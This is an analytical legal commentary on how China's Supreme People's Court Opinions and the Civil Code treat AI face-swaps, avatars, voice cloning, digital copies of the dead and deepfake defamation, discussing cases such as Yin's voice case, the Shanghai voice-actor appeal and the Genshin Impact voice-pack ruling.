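An avatar can resemble a real person without being a face swap. Sun's pictures of Cheng were drawings, yet the court found Cheng identifiable. It compared the face shape, pose and styling with the profile photograph, and it considered the group's conversation. Strangers might not have recognized Cheng if Sun had posted the same drawings on a website.

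A name can make up for an imperfect resemblance. In another of the Beijing cases, a public figure surnamed He (何) sued the company behind a bookkeeping app that let users create "AI companions". Users chose the companion's name, picture and relationship to them, such as girlfriend or mother. Many chose this public figure and uploaded photographs. The company's algorithms sorted these companions by relationship and recommended them to other users. Users also supplied text and pictures to "train" the character, which the app used to send flirtatious lines and picture memes in conversations.

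The court found that the company had violated the claimant's rights to name and portrait and the general personality right. It reasoned that the name, pictures and personality traits together transferred the claimant's whole image to the AI character. Users could easily feel that they were dealing with the real person. The company could not blame its users, because it had designed the app to encourage them. It had to apologise publicly and pay compensation, and it withdrew its appeal.

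This ruling probably carries more weight than most in the collection. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Supreme People's Court has designated both this case and the Yin voice case as typical cases, and that the Beijing court's other cases may have limited authority.

It also shows how a claim over a name can work under Article 4. Many people in China share the same name, so a name alone rarely identifies anyone, but a name attached to a face, a job and a way of speaking can. It is less clear how courts would treat a text-only chatbot that uses a real person's name and manner. Article 4's Chinese term for a digital likeness also appears in the April 2026 draft rules on digital humans. According to the lawyer Huang Chunlin (黄春林) in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, those rules define a digital human as a virtual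 digital image that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour or personality.

If courts borrowed this definition, a chatbot without a picture would fall outside the likeness rule, and the person it imitates would have to rely on the right to name in Article 1014 of the Code. The definition might also exclude still pictures, which would be strange because the Court had undressing software in mind. Regulators wrote the definition for companies that run digital humans, and courts don't have to follow it.

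Clothes and makeup are harder to protect than a face. In late March 2026 several bloggers, including models and enthusiasts of traditional dress, accused the makers of an AI series called *Peach Blossom Hairpin* of copying their faces, outfits and makeup. Cao reports that the platform Hongguo removed the series because the producer had not sufficiently proved that it complied with the rules on facial images. Hongguo's decision does not establish that a court would have found any of the bloggers identifiable.

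In a dispute over a fantasy series with more than 23 million views, a model named Ma took a more promising approach by complaining together with the photographer who had designed the makeup. The settlement covered both portrait rights and copyright.

#### A video whose original face is gone

The person whose face is replaced in a face swap is in a much weaker position. In the Beijing rulings of June 2024, Liao and Wu lost their portrait claims because the app had replaced their faces. China Daily's *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (2024) called the judgment Beijing's first on AI face-swapping software.

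The app's templates matched Liao's videos in makeup, hairstyle, clothing, movement, lighting and camera cuts. The court accepted that a portrait centres on the face but can include a distinctive part of the body or a highly recognisable movement. It held that what remained of Liao's videos did not qualify, because makeup, clothing and lighting can be separated from a particular person. It also found that the public would identify the person whose face replaced Liao's, and that the operator had not vilified, defaced or forged Liao's portrait by supplying the templates.

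The claim over personal information succeeded because the operator had processed information about Liao's face, even though viewers could no longer see it. To fit a new face into the footage, the algorithm had to combine features from a still photograph with some of the features and expressions in the original video.

Liao's followers could perhaps still tell whose video a template came from, but that does not make Liao recognisable as the person in it, which portrait rights require. Under the court's test, a dancer with one unmistakable move might keep a portrait claim even if their face were replaced with a stranger's.

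Copyright offers another way to sue, but it helps the person filmed only if they also own the copyright. The court said that any claim over the creative work in the videos belonged to the rights holder. In Shanghai, a photographer who owned the copyright in 13 videos sued a developer whose applet swapped the faces in them for commercial purposes, according to CMS's *China* (2026). China Justice Observer's *SPC's 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court included the resulting infringement ruling among its typical intellectual property cases for 2024.

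### What "unless the law provides otherwise" lets through

These words refer judges to permissions in other laws and create no exception of their own. The main permissions are the five uses in Article 1020 of the Code and the rule on news reporting and public scrutiny in Article 999. The Chinese word for "law" here (法律) normally means a statute of the national legislature. When the Court means to include regulations, as in the opening sentence of Article 4, it writes "laws and regulations". A platform's terms of service therefore cannot authorise a copy that would otherwise need consent, and a company that follows every labelling rule still needs permission to use the face.

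Some AI likenesses fit the exceptions easily. Police who publish an AI-aged picture of a child who disappeared ten years ago are carrying out their duties and protecting the child's interests. The parents could also rely on the child's interests.

News reporting is harder to rely on as a justification when journalists make the likeness themselves. A broadcaster would struggle to defend generating a video of a businessman reading out an email he wrote, because it could show the email on screen without using his portrait.

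Journalists can usually hide a source's face without needing an exception. If the source agrees and the replacement face resembles no real person, the result shows no identifiable likeness.

The Code's lack of an exception for satire matters because a satirist can dispute little of the claimant's case. The likeness has to be identifiable for the joke to work, and the satirist makes it in order to publish it. Suppose that after a company's food-poisoning scandal, someone posts an AI video in which the head of the company eats its product and faints. The maker could argue that the video serves the public interest by scrutinising the company's conduct. A judge applying Article 998 could also consider the target's occupation and the purpose of the video. The defence would have a reasonable chance if nobody could mistake the scene for real footage. The public-interest argument would not be available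 for a purely comic video, such as one of an actor falling into a pond.

None of the eight Beijing cases concerns satire of this kind. China IP Law Update translates the title of Cheng's case as a ruling against using AI to "parody and deface" portraits, which may mislead English readers because the Chinese word, 恶搞, is closer to a mocking spoof. Sun's pictures made no comment on anything Cheng had done, so the case does not establish that parody is unlawful. It does not protect satirists either, and they also risk a reputation claim if viewers believe the person really said the invented words.

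### Digital copies of the dead

Article 4 supports claims by a dead person's close relatives when someone makes or uses a digital likeness of that person without authorisation and this violates the person's name, portrait, reputation or similar interests. Their right to sue comes from Article 994 of the Code.

#### Which relatives may sue

Under Article 994, the dead person's spouse, children and parents may each sue. Other close relatives may sue only if the dead person left no spouse or children and the parents have also died. Article 1045 of the Code defines these other relatives as siblings, grandparents and grandchildren.

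Under Article 994, a dead singer's brother cannot sue over an AI concert while the singer's widow is alive, even if she does nothing. Fans and managers can never bring this claim. The protection ends after a few generations because great-grandchildren are not close relatives, so nobody could use the article to stop an avatar of a Tang dynasty poet.

#### What they must show

Relatives have to prove their relationship to the dead person and show that the defendant made or used the likeness without authorisation. They do not have to show that the defendant published it, since the text covers making a likeness as well as using one.

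They also have to show a violation of one of the protected interests, which can be read in two ways. Newsgd says that the likeness must damage the person's "name, image or reputation", which suggests that it must be degrading. But the Chinese phrase, 受到侵害, is also the ordinary wording for infringement, and Article 994 uses it too. Unauthorised use alone can infringe a living person's portrait right, and the same could be true for the dead. 骨朵网络影视 treats any unauthorised use of a dead performer's likeness as infringement.

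Under the broader reading, a dead actor's children could sue over a tasteful advertisement that used the actor's face if nobody had asked them. Under the narrower reading, they would also have to show something such as mockery or a false endorsement. The broader reading seems to fit the Code better because the Code protects a dead person's portrait separately from their reputation.

#### When the family orders the copy

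Often the dead person's own family wants the copy. Xue Hanlin, a graduate student in AI at Peking University, built an AI version of his father, who had died of a heart attack in 2021, aged 43. Xue gave it more than 3,000 chat messages and added voice cloning and a real-time avatar, according to 冷杉RECORD's *AI“复活”父亲后，一对东亚父子的赛博和解* (2026). The work took a little over three hours. Xue later got his father's phone from his mother to add more data, and strangers offered him tens of thousands of yuan to make AI versions of their own dead relatives. A commentary from the labour news site 中工网, *AI“复活”逝者要有清晰边界* (2026), used his story to call for clear limits on the practice.

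Companies already supply such copies. On 12 September 2026, five days after the Court released the Opinions, a company in Hunan made a mother an AI video of her late son, a 23-year-old organ donor. She wept and said the words were like something he would say, as 齐鲁晚报 reported in *妈妈看到AI复活的儿子泪流满面* (2026).

Article 4 does not specify whose authorisation such a copy needs. The best authorisation would be the dead person's permission, given while alive. Without it, it would make sense to ask the relatives who could otherwise sue. Xue's mother helped him, but his father's parents, if still alive, have the same right to sue as she does.

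A dead person's relatives cannot do whatever they like, even if they all agree, because Article 4's general prohibition on breaking the law or offending public order and good morals also covers the dead. A dead person's phone also contains messages from living people, who keep their own rights to privacy and personal information.

#### When relatives disagree

Suppose a mother orders a video of her dead son from a company, and his widow objects. Both are among the relatives who may sue, and neither Article 994 nor the Opinions ranks one above the other. Personality rights cannot be inherited, so the mother cannot license her son's likeness as her property. Her contract with the company should therefore not stop the widow from suing the company or the mother.

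The widow might still lose, because a court would probably hesitate to treat a video that a grieving mother watches at home as a violation of her son's portrait. The court could consider the video's purpose and reach, as Article 998 requires in cases about living people. The widow would have a much stronger case if the mother used the video to sell goods on a livestream.

The son's own wishes would be a better guide than the order in which his relatives objected. Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law already lets close relatives consult, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise. A court could likewise put the dead person's wishes first in a dispute over a digital likeness. If the son left no instructions, a careful company would ask for written agreement from his widow, his children and both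 his parents before making the video.

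## Copying a person's voice

Article 4 treats voices in a separate sentence from faces and names. Under the Supreme People's Court's text, a person who sues over a copied voice has to show that:

- the person did not consent
- the defendant used the person's voice as training material
- the defendant imitated features such as the person's timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation
- this generated a synthetic voice that identifies the person

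As with faces, courts should then uphold the claim unless the law provides otherwise.

Timbre is the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart when both say the same word at the same pitch. In the Chinese text, the list of features ends with 等 ("and so on"), so a court can consider others, such as a laugh or a stammer. The text does not specify whether a clone has to match all three named features. A crude clone may capture someone's timbre but read every sentence in the same flat tone. If the person's colleagues still recognize the voice immediately, a court would have little reason to dismiss the claim over the wrong intonation.

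Consent has to cover the cloning itself. A Hangzhou court found that a company had used an AI version of a former employee's voice without their informed consent (People's Daily Online (人民网), *离职员工声音被AI化用于配音，是合法使用吗？*, 2026).

The clause on voices, unlike the one on likenesses, also covers a copy that nobody uses or publishes. If a man cloned his former wife's voice, had it read out an apology she never made, and kept the file to himself, her claim would meet every condition of the clause. The Court has not explained why it treats voices more strictly, but the result is close to the Civil Code's rule on making portraits.

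The clause applies only if someone generates a recognisable voice, so training a model on recordings is not enough. If a company trains a model on recordings of 500 call-centre workers and the model's speech sounds like none of them, no worker can rely on the clause. The workers might still have a claim over their personal information, which depends partly on Article 6 of the Opinions.

### The Yin case

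The three vocal features in Article 4 also appear in the Beijing Internet Court's judgment of 23 April 2024 in the case of voice-over artist Yin. A cultural media company had commissioned recordings from Yin and owned the copyright in them. She later found her voice in works circulating on several well-known apps and traced it to a text-to-speech product. Users entered text and adjusted the settings, and the product read the text aloud in her voice.

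Five companies were involved in getting Yin's voice from the recording studio to those users. The media company had given Yin's audio to a software company under an agreement that let it use, copy and modify the data for commercial or other purposes, according to the Supreme People's Court's account of the case, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). The software company built the product from Yin's voice alone and sold it through another company's cloud platform. The last company connected the product to its own platform through a programming interface, without altering the voice.

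| Company | Role | Court's order |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural media company | Commissioned the recordings and passed them on | Pay compensation jointly with the software company |
| Software company | Turned the recordings into a text-to-speech product | Apologise and pay compensation |
| Network technology company | Ran the cloud platform that sold the product | None |
| Technology development company | Ordered the product for the company that offered it to users | None |
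| Intelligent technology company | Offered the voice to users on its own platform | Apologise |

Yin claimed 600,000 yuan and received 250,000, according to a case summary from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO (2025). The court based the amount on the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played the recordings. The companies had already withdrawn the products, so the court did not order anyone to stop. None of the parties appealed.

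#### How the court identified the voice

The court described a voice as distinctive, stable and able to call up thoughts or feelings about a particular person, according to the summary translated by China IP Law Update. Someone who has heard a voice repeatedly, or for a long time, can tell whose it is. An AI voice is therefore identifiable if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can connect it with the person through its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation.

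This test was fairly easy to apply to Yin. The court examined the AI voice and found it highly consistent with hers on all three features. It also knew that the software company had used only her voice. Marks & Clerk's *China New Ruling on Non-Infringement of Personality Rights by AI Voice* notes that the defendant had admitted this, which removed any real dispute about whose voice it was. Few later claimants have had the benefit of such an admission.

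#### Why the copyright licence did not help

The media company owned the recordings and could copy and distribute them, or license others to do so. But the court held that this ownership did not include a right to let others process Yin's voice with AI. The media company's agreement with the software company therefore could not authorize that processing, however broadly it was worded, because Yin had never given the media company permission to allow it.

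A voice clone gives its holder more than a licence to use a recording does, because it can be made to say things the speaker never said. A narrator who agrees to record a detective novel, for example, has not agreed to have their voice used in loan advertisements for years afterwards. Marks & Clerk's *China’s First AI Voice Personality Rights Infringement Rulings and Implications* advises companies to obtain separate permissions for the original recording and for AI use.

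#### Who was at fault

According to the Supreme People's Court's account, all five companies had used Yin's voice without her permission and infringed her voice interests. Only the media company and the software company had to pay, because they had used her voice without valid authorisation and were at fault. The company that offered the voice to users did not have to pay because it had bought the product at a reasonable price, did not know that Yin had not agreed, and could reasonably assume that someone had obtained her permission. WIPO reports that it still had to apologise.

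That company did not have to pay because it had acted in good faith, but the court still made an order against it. The media company did not have to apologise because Yin had asked only the software company and the company that offered her voice to users to do so.

### Who has to recognise the voice

Article 4 requires that a synthetic voice be "capable of identifying" the person, but does not specify who must be able to recognize them. Most voice actors are unknown to the public by name, so whether they have a claim can depend on whose recognition counts.

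A well-known speaker can more easily show that a cloned voice is recognizable as theirs. In another case that China IP Law Update translates, Li, who was known for work in education and childcare, found videos that used footage of Li's public talks and an AI voice close to Li's own to sell books on family education. The Beijing Internet Court held that a certain range of listeners could match the voice to Li and nobody else. Li's reputation helped, because people watching a video about parenting books were likely to think of a parenting expert they already knew.

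The bookseller had commissioned a livestreamer to promote its books, and the livestreamer published the videos. The court held the bookseller jointly liable even though it had not made them, because it profited from the sales, was able to review the videos and should have checked whether Li had agreed. The bookseller had to apologise and pay compensation.

A court in Chengdu was much stricter in December 2024. A professional voice actor claimed that a voice called "Meng Shuai" in a voice app was his. He was not famous, but he argued that advertisers and production companies would know him. He submitted four voiceprint reports with similarity scores between 88.32 and 95.35 percent. The app's operator submitted two reports with scores of 65.36 and 63.46 percent, and said it had trained the model on open-source or licensed data without cloning any individual.

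The judges listened to both voices in court and accepted that they were similar. They gave the voiceprint reports no weight. They found that neither voice was distinctive enough for the general public to connect the AI version with the actor. He lost because, without proof of infringement, he had to tolerate similarity "within reasonable limits". Marks & Clerk reports criticism that this standard leaves most voice actors unprotected, since their voices are familiar to clients but not to the public. The criticism is fair, because an actor loses work when a client can buy the clone instead, whether or not the public recognises the voice.

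The two sets of reports differed by about 20 to 30 percentage points on what should have been the same pair of voices, which gives some support to the judges' distrust of the reports. This difference is a better reason to appoint a neutral expert, as a court in Shanghai did, than to reject the claim.

### The Shanghai case

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after the Supreme People's Court released the Opinions, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court decided an appeal in the city's first case over an AI-generated voice. *当AI“说”出你的声音，该怎么证明被侵权了？* (Shangguan News 上观新闻, 2026) uses the pseudonym Wang Lin for the claimant, a voice actor. In January 2025, a friend asked her whether she had made an advertisement. A company's online campaign to recruit users was playing messages such as "congratulations, you've won" in what sounded like her voice.

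Wang had never recorded those words. She had the audio notarised and sued for 300,000 yuan. The company agreed that its AI had generated the messages but said it could not determine what material had gone into the model, because the employees responsible had left.

#### The judges' disagreement over expert evidence

More than a dozen judges and assistants at the first court met in August 2025 to discuss whether to order an expert comparison. Everyone at the meeting could hear the resemblance, but some thought Wang should lose without a comparison, since she had brought little more than her own and a friend's impression. Others thought the court could listen for itself, as it would look at a photograph in a portrait case, and that it was unfair to demand technical evidence from someone with no access to the company's data.

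The objection to judging by ear was that a trained voice actor can imitate many voices, so a resemblance might have another explanation. More than two-thirds of those present favoured a voice comparison, which was expensive. Wang, who did not live in Shanghai, had to pay in advance and travel to the city, and she hesitated before agreeing.

The experts compared the campaign audio with a new recording of Wang. They measured 28 indicators based on formants, the frequencies amplified by the shape of a speaker's vocal tract. On 24 of them, the two voices differed by less than 10 percent. The experts declined to say whether the AI voice was Wang's and left that to the judges.

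Formants mostly reflect timbre, so the comparison gave the court much better evidence about timbre than about intonation and pronunciation, the other two features in Article 4. Wang still won, so a claimant probably does not need separate proof of those two features if the overall resemblance is strong.

#### How the court inferred the training

Wang could not show that her recordings had gone into the model, so the first court borrowed a test from copyright law. Under that test, someone who had access to a work and produced something substantially similar must explain the similarity. Wang had published her work openly online, so the company could have obtained it, and the expert comparison established that the voices were similar. The company therefore had to explain where its voice came from, and the court did not accept the departure of its staff as an explanation.

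The appeal court agreed and upheld an award of 50,000 yuan. According to Kankan News (看看新闻), *配音员声音被AI“偷”走，上海首例AI合成声音侵权案终审宣判* (2026), the court stated the rule in almost the same words as Article 4. The award was low partly because the audio was a routine prompt that was online only briefly, and the voice actor had a small public following.

Like the Chengdu court, the Shanghai appeal court referred to the ordinary public. It held that the voices were similar enough for ordinary people to connect them with one person. Since it accepted that few people knew Wang, it must have meant that people who heard both voices would take them for the same speaker, not that they already knew her. On that approach, fame affects how much a voice is worth, but an unknown actor can still win. This is the better reading of Article 4, which does not require fame, though no judgment yet binds courts elsewhere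 to follow it.

### Impressionists and people who sound alike

Article 4 concerns generative AI, so it does not cover a comedian who imitates a film star on stage without software. The star could sue if the comedian insulted them or traded under the star's name, but the Code's rules on portraits are a poor basis for banning impressions, because the voice is also the comedian's own.

The problem is harder if a company wants the star's voice, cannot get permission, and instead pays the comedian to record ten hours of the impression, then trains a model on those recordings. The comedian has agreed to everything, and the company never trained the model on the star's own voice. On a literal reading, the star's claim fails the second condition of the voice clause even if every listener recognises the star.

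The star would do better to rely on the Code's ban on forgery, since forging a voice does not obviously require a recording of it. Wu Dan, an appeal judge in Wang's case, took a similar view in comments to Kankan News. Wu said the law protects the personal identity that a voice carries, so it matters whether people can identify the person, not which algorithm produced the sound.

That principle needs exceptions. Some people naturally sound like a celebrity, and they may want to license their voices too. Suppose a narrator who happens to sound like a famous newsreader sells an AI version of their voice under their own name. The voice identifies the narrator, at least to people who know them, and the newsreader should have to tolerate the resemblance. The Chengdu court's duty of tolerance makes more sense here than it did against an actor who suspected that a company had copied him. The newsreader's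 case would be much stronger if the narrator advertised the voice with hints about the evening news.

A company with good records could name the narrator and produce the contract, and so answer the question that the company in Wang's case could not. It might still have to show that it had not misled the public, since the Shanghai appeal court also counted that company's failure to show this against it.

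### Blended voices

Developers can mix recordings of several people to make a new voice. If the result sounds like no particular person, none of them has a claim under Article 4. If it still sounds like one of them, the use of other people's recordings should make no difference, because the clause does not require the defendant to have used only one person's voice.

Blending training data makes it harder to prove whose recordings were used. In the Chengdu case, the operator relied on mixed training data, and the court did not make it disclose the sources. Nobody established whether the actor's recordings were among them. If the court had followed the later Shanghai approach, the operator would probably have needed to produce more than its own description of the data.

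A cloned voice can stay close to the original even when the model is also trained on other material, as a dispute over the video game *Genshin Impact* shows. A company sold voice packs that let users speak in online chats as any of 63 characters from the game. It admitted training its model on the characters' audio, mixed with other material, without permission, but argued that the law protects only the distinctive, directly recognisable voice of a specific person. An expert comparison found little deviation between the sample clips and the original characters' voices, according to China National Radio's (央广网) *“克隆”游戏《原神》角色声音被判罚 AI变声服务如何越了界？* (2026).

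A court in Pudong, Shanghai, awarded the game's operator 750,000 yuan. It treated the characters' voices as commercial signs that players associate with the game, and copying them as unfair competition. The operator did not win under the rules on personality rights, since a company has no voice of its own. Using character pictures and animated scenes to advertise the packs infringed copyright. The voice actors had assigned their economic interests in the performances to the operator by contract, which strengthened its claim.

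Judge Xu Hongtao said that this protection did not conflict with the actors' own personality rights. An actor whose natural voice remained recognisable in a pack could presumably bring a separate claim. Xu also said that businesses may reasonably imitate voices by drawing on common ways of speaking and basic vocal qualities. Anyone may therefore use a deep, slow "villain" voice, as long as it does not copy one particular villain.

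A blended voice might remind half its listeners of one singer and half of another. Neither singer would easily win a claim, because the court in Li's case looked for a one-to-one match between the voice and a person.

### Clones made from a few seconds of audio

The second condition of the voice clause describes an older way of cloning, in which a developer collected many recordings of one speaker and trained a model to reproduce that voice. Many newer systems are trained once, on large numbers of speakers, and then need only a short sample to clone a voice that was not in the training data. The system converts the sample into numbers that describe the speaker and uses them to guide the speech it generates, without changing the model.

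The finance channel of the state broadcaster CCTV cloned a voice from a one-second audio sample, according to the consumer technology outlet 购机指南 in *配音演员如何证明AI广告播音腔盗用了自己的声音？* (2026).

An engineer would not call that second of audio "training material" (训练语料). If courts read the term the same way, the clause would not cover the cheapest and quickest form of voice cloning, which is also the form a scammer is most likely to use to imitate a relative on a call. The Court is very unlikely to have intended this, because it introduced the whole article as a response to AI face-swapping and voice imitation.

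A judge could avoid the problem by reading "training material" to mean any recording that someone feeds into an AI system to obtain the voice, but the drafters chose a technical term, and People's Court Daily repeated it without suggesting a wider meaning. It is simpler to rely on the Code, because the Opinions only guide judges in applying it, and it protects voices without mentioning training. The court's rule in Yin's case also covered any AI-processed voice that listeners could identify. A victim of a one-second clone should therefore plead Articles 1019 and 1023 of the Code and use Article 4 of the Opinions as support. The result should be the same, though the defendant gains an argument that better drafting would have prevented.

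### Training on published recordings

Article 6 of the Opinions seems more permissive. It generally lets developers train on lawfully published personal information within a reasonable scope, unless the person has clearly refused or the effect on their rights is major enough to require consent.

To decide what is reasonable, courts consider whether the processing is necessary and appropriate for the model's purpose, how sensitive the information is and how it might affect the person. They also consider the setting in which the person published it and the uses the person could have expected.

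Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar, wrote in *已公开个人信息保护和利用的规则建构* (2022) that Chinese law treats published personal information as a separate category and reduces the individual's control over it to a right to opt out.

#### Silence under Articles 4 and 6

If a voice actor posts samples online without mentioning AI, the lack of a refusal helps a developer under Article 6, while the lack of consent helps the actor under Article 4. The two articles are compatible because Article 6 concerns personal information that goes into a model, and Article 4 concerns a recognisable voice in its output. For example, a developer may be entitled to use a podcast to train a model on Mandarin pronunciation, but still infringe the presenter's voice interests if the model later generates speech in the presenter's recognisable voice.

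Wang had published her work. A developer defending its training under Article 6 would stress that fact, but in her case the Shanghai courts treated it as a reason to believe that the company could have copied her.

Article 6 would not have protected the software company in Yin's case, even if her recordings had been public. The product was designed to reproduce her voice and could replace her in her profession. That is a major effect in the ordinary sense of the term, and few narrators would expect it when they record a book.

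#### Whether published voices need separate consent

Using voice recordings for general training is the more difficult case. As with ordinary photographs, there is disagreement over whether a published recording always needs separate consent or needs it only when someone uses it to identify the speaker or in a way that threatens their dignity.

You Yunting quotes extracts from an explanatory note on the Opinions published by the Supreme People's Court. According to the extracts, developers who train on public data will inevitably take in personal information, and requiring consent every time would create huge technical and commercial obstacles. The note acknowledges that faces and other biometric information are sensitive and calls for greater caution in handling them, but it leaves courts to assess the risk case by case, respecting what the person really wanted.

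You finds this contorted, because the statute's requirement of separate consent should leave courts nothing to assess.

According to the note, a platform that promises not to use posts for AI training and then does so may exceed the reasonable scope. You also asks whether a platform could make training reasonable by announcing it in the user agreement. That seems plausible for ordinary text, but You doubts that courts should accept such a general agreement in place of separate consent for faces and voices.

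A leading Chinese video generator illustrates You's doubt that general training and the copying of individuals can stay separate. It let users generate videos of Hollywood stars on its first day, then blocked such videos the next day after film companies protested. Because the block came so quickly, it probably restricted what users could request without changing what the model could generate.

The note's distinction is even harder to maintain for voices. A system can clone a voice from a short sample because it learned in training which features distinguish one speaker from another, so it relies on its general knowledge of voices to copy a particular one. A court applying the distinction would have to look at what the developer built the system to do and how the developer controls its output, since the training data alone would show little.

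Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University argues in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* (2024) for relaxing the Personal Information Protection Law at the training stage, partly by broadly interpreting the purpose for which people published their information. Zhang would still require consent for unpublished material, so a developer could not train on private voice messages without it. Zhang would also let developers defend against a damages claim by showing that they had met regulatory requirements.

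That proposal is easier to accept for a speech-recognition model, which turns the presenter's words into text, than for a model that can speak in the presenter's voice. The second kind of model exposes the presenter to a risk that did not exist when they published the recording, and a right to opt out does little for people who never learn that a developer has used their recordings. Zhang acknowledges that technical limits restrict how far people can exercise their rights. Removing one speaker's influence from a finished model is much harder than leaving their recordings out of the training data. A voice actor who objects to training is therefore better off stating the refusal beside the published samples before anyone collects them.

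## False statements and AI-generated false news

The claims over copied faces and voices do not depend on what the copy says or does. A separate sentence in Article 4 covers that. Under the Supreme People's Court's text, a court must find a violation of the right to reputation where:

- someone operates an AI-generated likeness or voice
- the likeness or voice identifies a particular real person
- the operator uses it to behave improperly or to make false statements
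- this lowers the standing of that person or of someone else

The Chinese text requires both of the last two conditions, but English-language coverage presented them as alternatives. Xinhua wrote of using AI faces or voices to "spread false claims or damage someone's reputation", and Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026) has a similar "or". If someone clones a football commentator's voice to announce the wrong kick-off time, the statement is false but doesn't damage the commentator's reputation, so the commentator can sue over the voice but not over reputation.

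Unlike the sentences on faces and voices, this one does not mention consent, so an actor who licensed a digital double to an advertiser can still sue if the advertiser makes the double confess to taking drugs. The sentence also omits the words "unless the law provides otherwise", but this probably changes little, because the Civil Code's defences for news reporting apply anyway.

"Improper conduct" covers fakes in which nobody speaks, such as a video of a teacher taking an envelope of cash from a parent. It may also cover invented opinions. If a deepfake shows a mayor calling the people of the next town lazy, the remark is hard to call false because it is an opinion. A judge could treat the remark as improper conduct, or reason that attributing it to the mayor is false.

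The Chinese verb for "operate", 操控, implies that someone is controlling the copy. It fits a person who writes the script or drives an avatar live, but not someone who only forwards the clip. A claimant would have to sue the forwarder under Article 1024 of the Code, the general ban on insult and defamation. Where a model generates a false statement unprompted, as in the case reported in MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026), the notice rule in Article 7 applies instead.

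### One video with two victims

Suppose a hospital dismisses a porter, who then makes a deepfake video in which the head surgeon says that an anaesthetist was drunk during an operation in which a patient died. The surgeon never said this, and the anaesthetist was sober. The porter posts the video to a chat group of 300 local patients.

The anaesthetist has no portrait or voice claim because their face and voice do not appear. The words "or of someone else" in Article 4 confirm that a deepfake of one person can defame another. To win, the anaesthetist has to show that the accusation reached other people and lowered their opinion of the anaesthetist. Messages in the group and patients' requests for a different anaesthetist would help to show this.

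The surgeon has strong portrait and voice claims, which do not depend on what others think of the surgeon. The reputation claim is less certain. Patients may think the surgeon knew about the drinking and did nothing until someone died, but they may also admire the surgeon for speaking out, in which case the surgeon's reputation has not suffered.

If the accusation of drunkenness is true, the anaesthetist's claim fails, but the surgeon can still sue over the copied face and voice. If the porter labels the video as AI-generated, viewers will probably stop believing that the surgeon made the accusation, but they may still believe the accusation itself. The label would therefore weaken the surgeon's reputation claim more than the anaesthetist's.

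The anaesthetist might also sue the surgeon first, believing the video to be real. The surgeon would then want the technical help that Article 17 offers for establishing facts. Once the court accepts that the video is fake, they have the same opponent.

The person whose face or voice is copied is often also the target of the false statement. Si Yanli of the Supreme People's Court gave China Youth Daily the example of someone using a face swap to spread a sexual rumour about the person whose face it shows.

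### What the Opinions omit

The Opinions contain no rule specifically on false news. Apart from the sentence on reputation, they have only general provisions on crime and on falsehoods in court proceedings.

The rules on evidence and filings in Articles 17 to 19 would apply if the porter were sued and submitted an AI-made recording of the surgeon admitting to the remark. They do not apply to the video in the chat group.

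Article 20 concerns crime, and People's Court Daily lists fraud, insult, defamation, violations of personal information and evading the monitoring of driver-assistance systems. The list is open-ended but includes no offence of spreading rumours or false news. In its account of the drafting, People's Court Daily illustrates the article with a driver who fits a device to fool the monitoring system and causes an accident.

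Article 2 comes closest to addressing AI-generated false news. It calls for severe punishment of people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes that endanger national security, infringe citizens' rights or disrupt social order. A false report of a disaster can fall into the last group, but Article 2 does not define an offence, so a prosecutor still needs to rely on one in the Criminal Law.

Xinhua's English report lists "AI-generated false information" among the subjects of the Opinions, but its later paragraphs show that this refers to AI hallucinations. The phrase may have led some readers to expect the Opinions to say more about false news.

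Gao Jianxin and colleagues at the Beijing police, in *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* (2025), list false content among the AI risks that can lead to new kinds of crime. They argue that the law still has gaps that need to be filled. Article 20 adds no offence, but the gap is probably smaller for false news than for some other AI crimes. The existing rumour offences depend on what a person spreads and the consequences, regardless of the tool used.

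Which of the existing laws applies depends mainly on whom the story harms:

| False story | Who can act | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-written article accuses a named restaurant owner of reusing waste oil | The owner | Civil Code, Article 1024 |
| An AI-generated picture shows a dam bursting, with no identifiable person in it | The police and prosecutors | Public-security and criminal law |
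| A copy of a real newsreader announces that the dam has burst | The newsreader, and the police and prosecutors | Both |

### Stories that defame a named person

The restaurant owner can rely on Article 1024 of the Civil Code and does not need Article 4 of the Opinions. If the news article contained only text, the owner could not use Article 4's reputation clause, because there is no likeness or voice. If the restaurant is a company, it can sue as well.

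Police can also detain someone who invents facts to defame another person, and under Article 246 of the Criminal Law a serious case carries up to three years in prison. A 2013 judicial interpretation treats online defamation as serious if, for example, at least 5,000 people view the post or users repost it at least 500 times. The victim normally has to bring the prosecution. State prosecutors take over only if the defamation seriously harms social order or the national interest.

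In July 2020 a man in Hangzhou filmed a woman collecting a parcel. He and a friend then faked a chat that made it look as if she was having an affair with a courier, and the story spread widely online. She brought a private prosecution, which the authorities converted into a public one, and in April 2021 a court gave both men one-year suspended sentences. The men wrote both sides of the chat without AI, but a model could now write it in seconds and add a video.

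Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court said during the legislature's 2026 annual session that people were increasingly using AI-generated false information and deepfakes to insult and defame others online. According to People's Court Daily, Zhou said such cases were hard to investigate and involved long chains of responsibility and unclear legal boundaries.

In September 2023, the Supreme People's Court, the national prosecution office and the Ministry of Public Security issued guidance on online abuse. It calls for heavier punishment where the offender invented a sexual story or used generative AI such as deep synthesis to publish illegal information, and a face-swapped sexual rumour meets both conditions.

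#### When a news outlet repeats the story

The Code gives some protection to people who report news or scrutinise others' conduct in the public interest. Under Article 1025, they are not liable for harming someone's reputation unless they:

- fabricate or distort facts
- fail to take reasonable steps to verify seriously inaccurate material that came from someone else
- use insulting language to disparage the person

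Anyone who generates a fake confession has fabricated facts and cannot use this defence. The case is harder when a news outlet believed the fake. Suppose an anonymous account sends a local news site a deepfake of a factory owner admitting to dumping chemicals in a river, and the site, believing it is real, publishes it within the hour.

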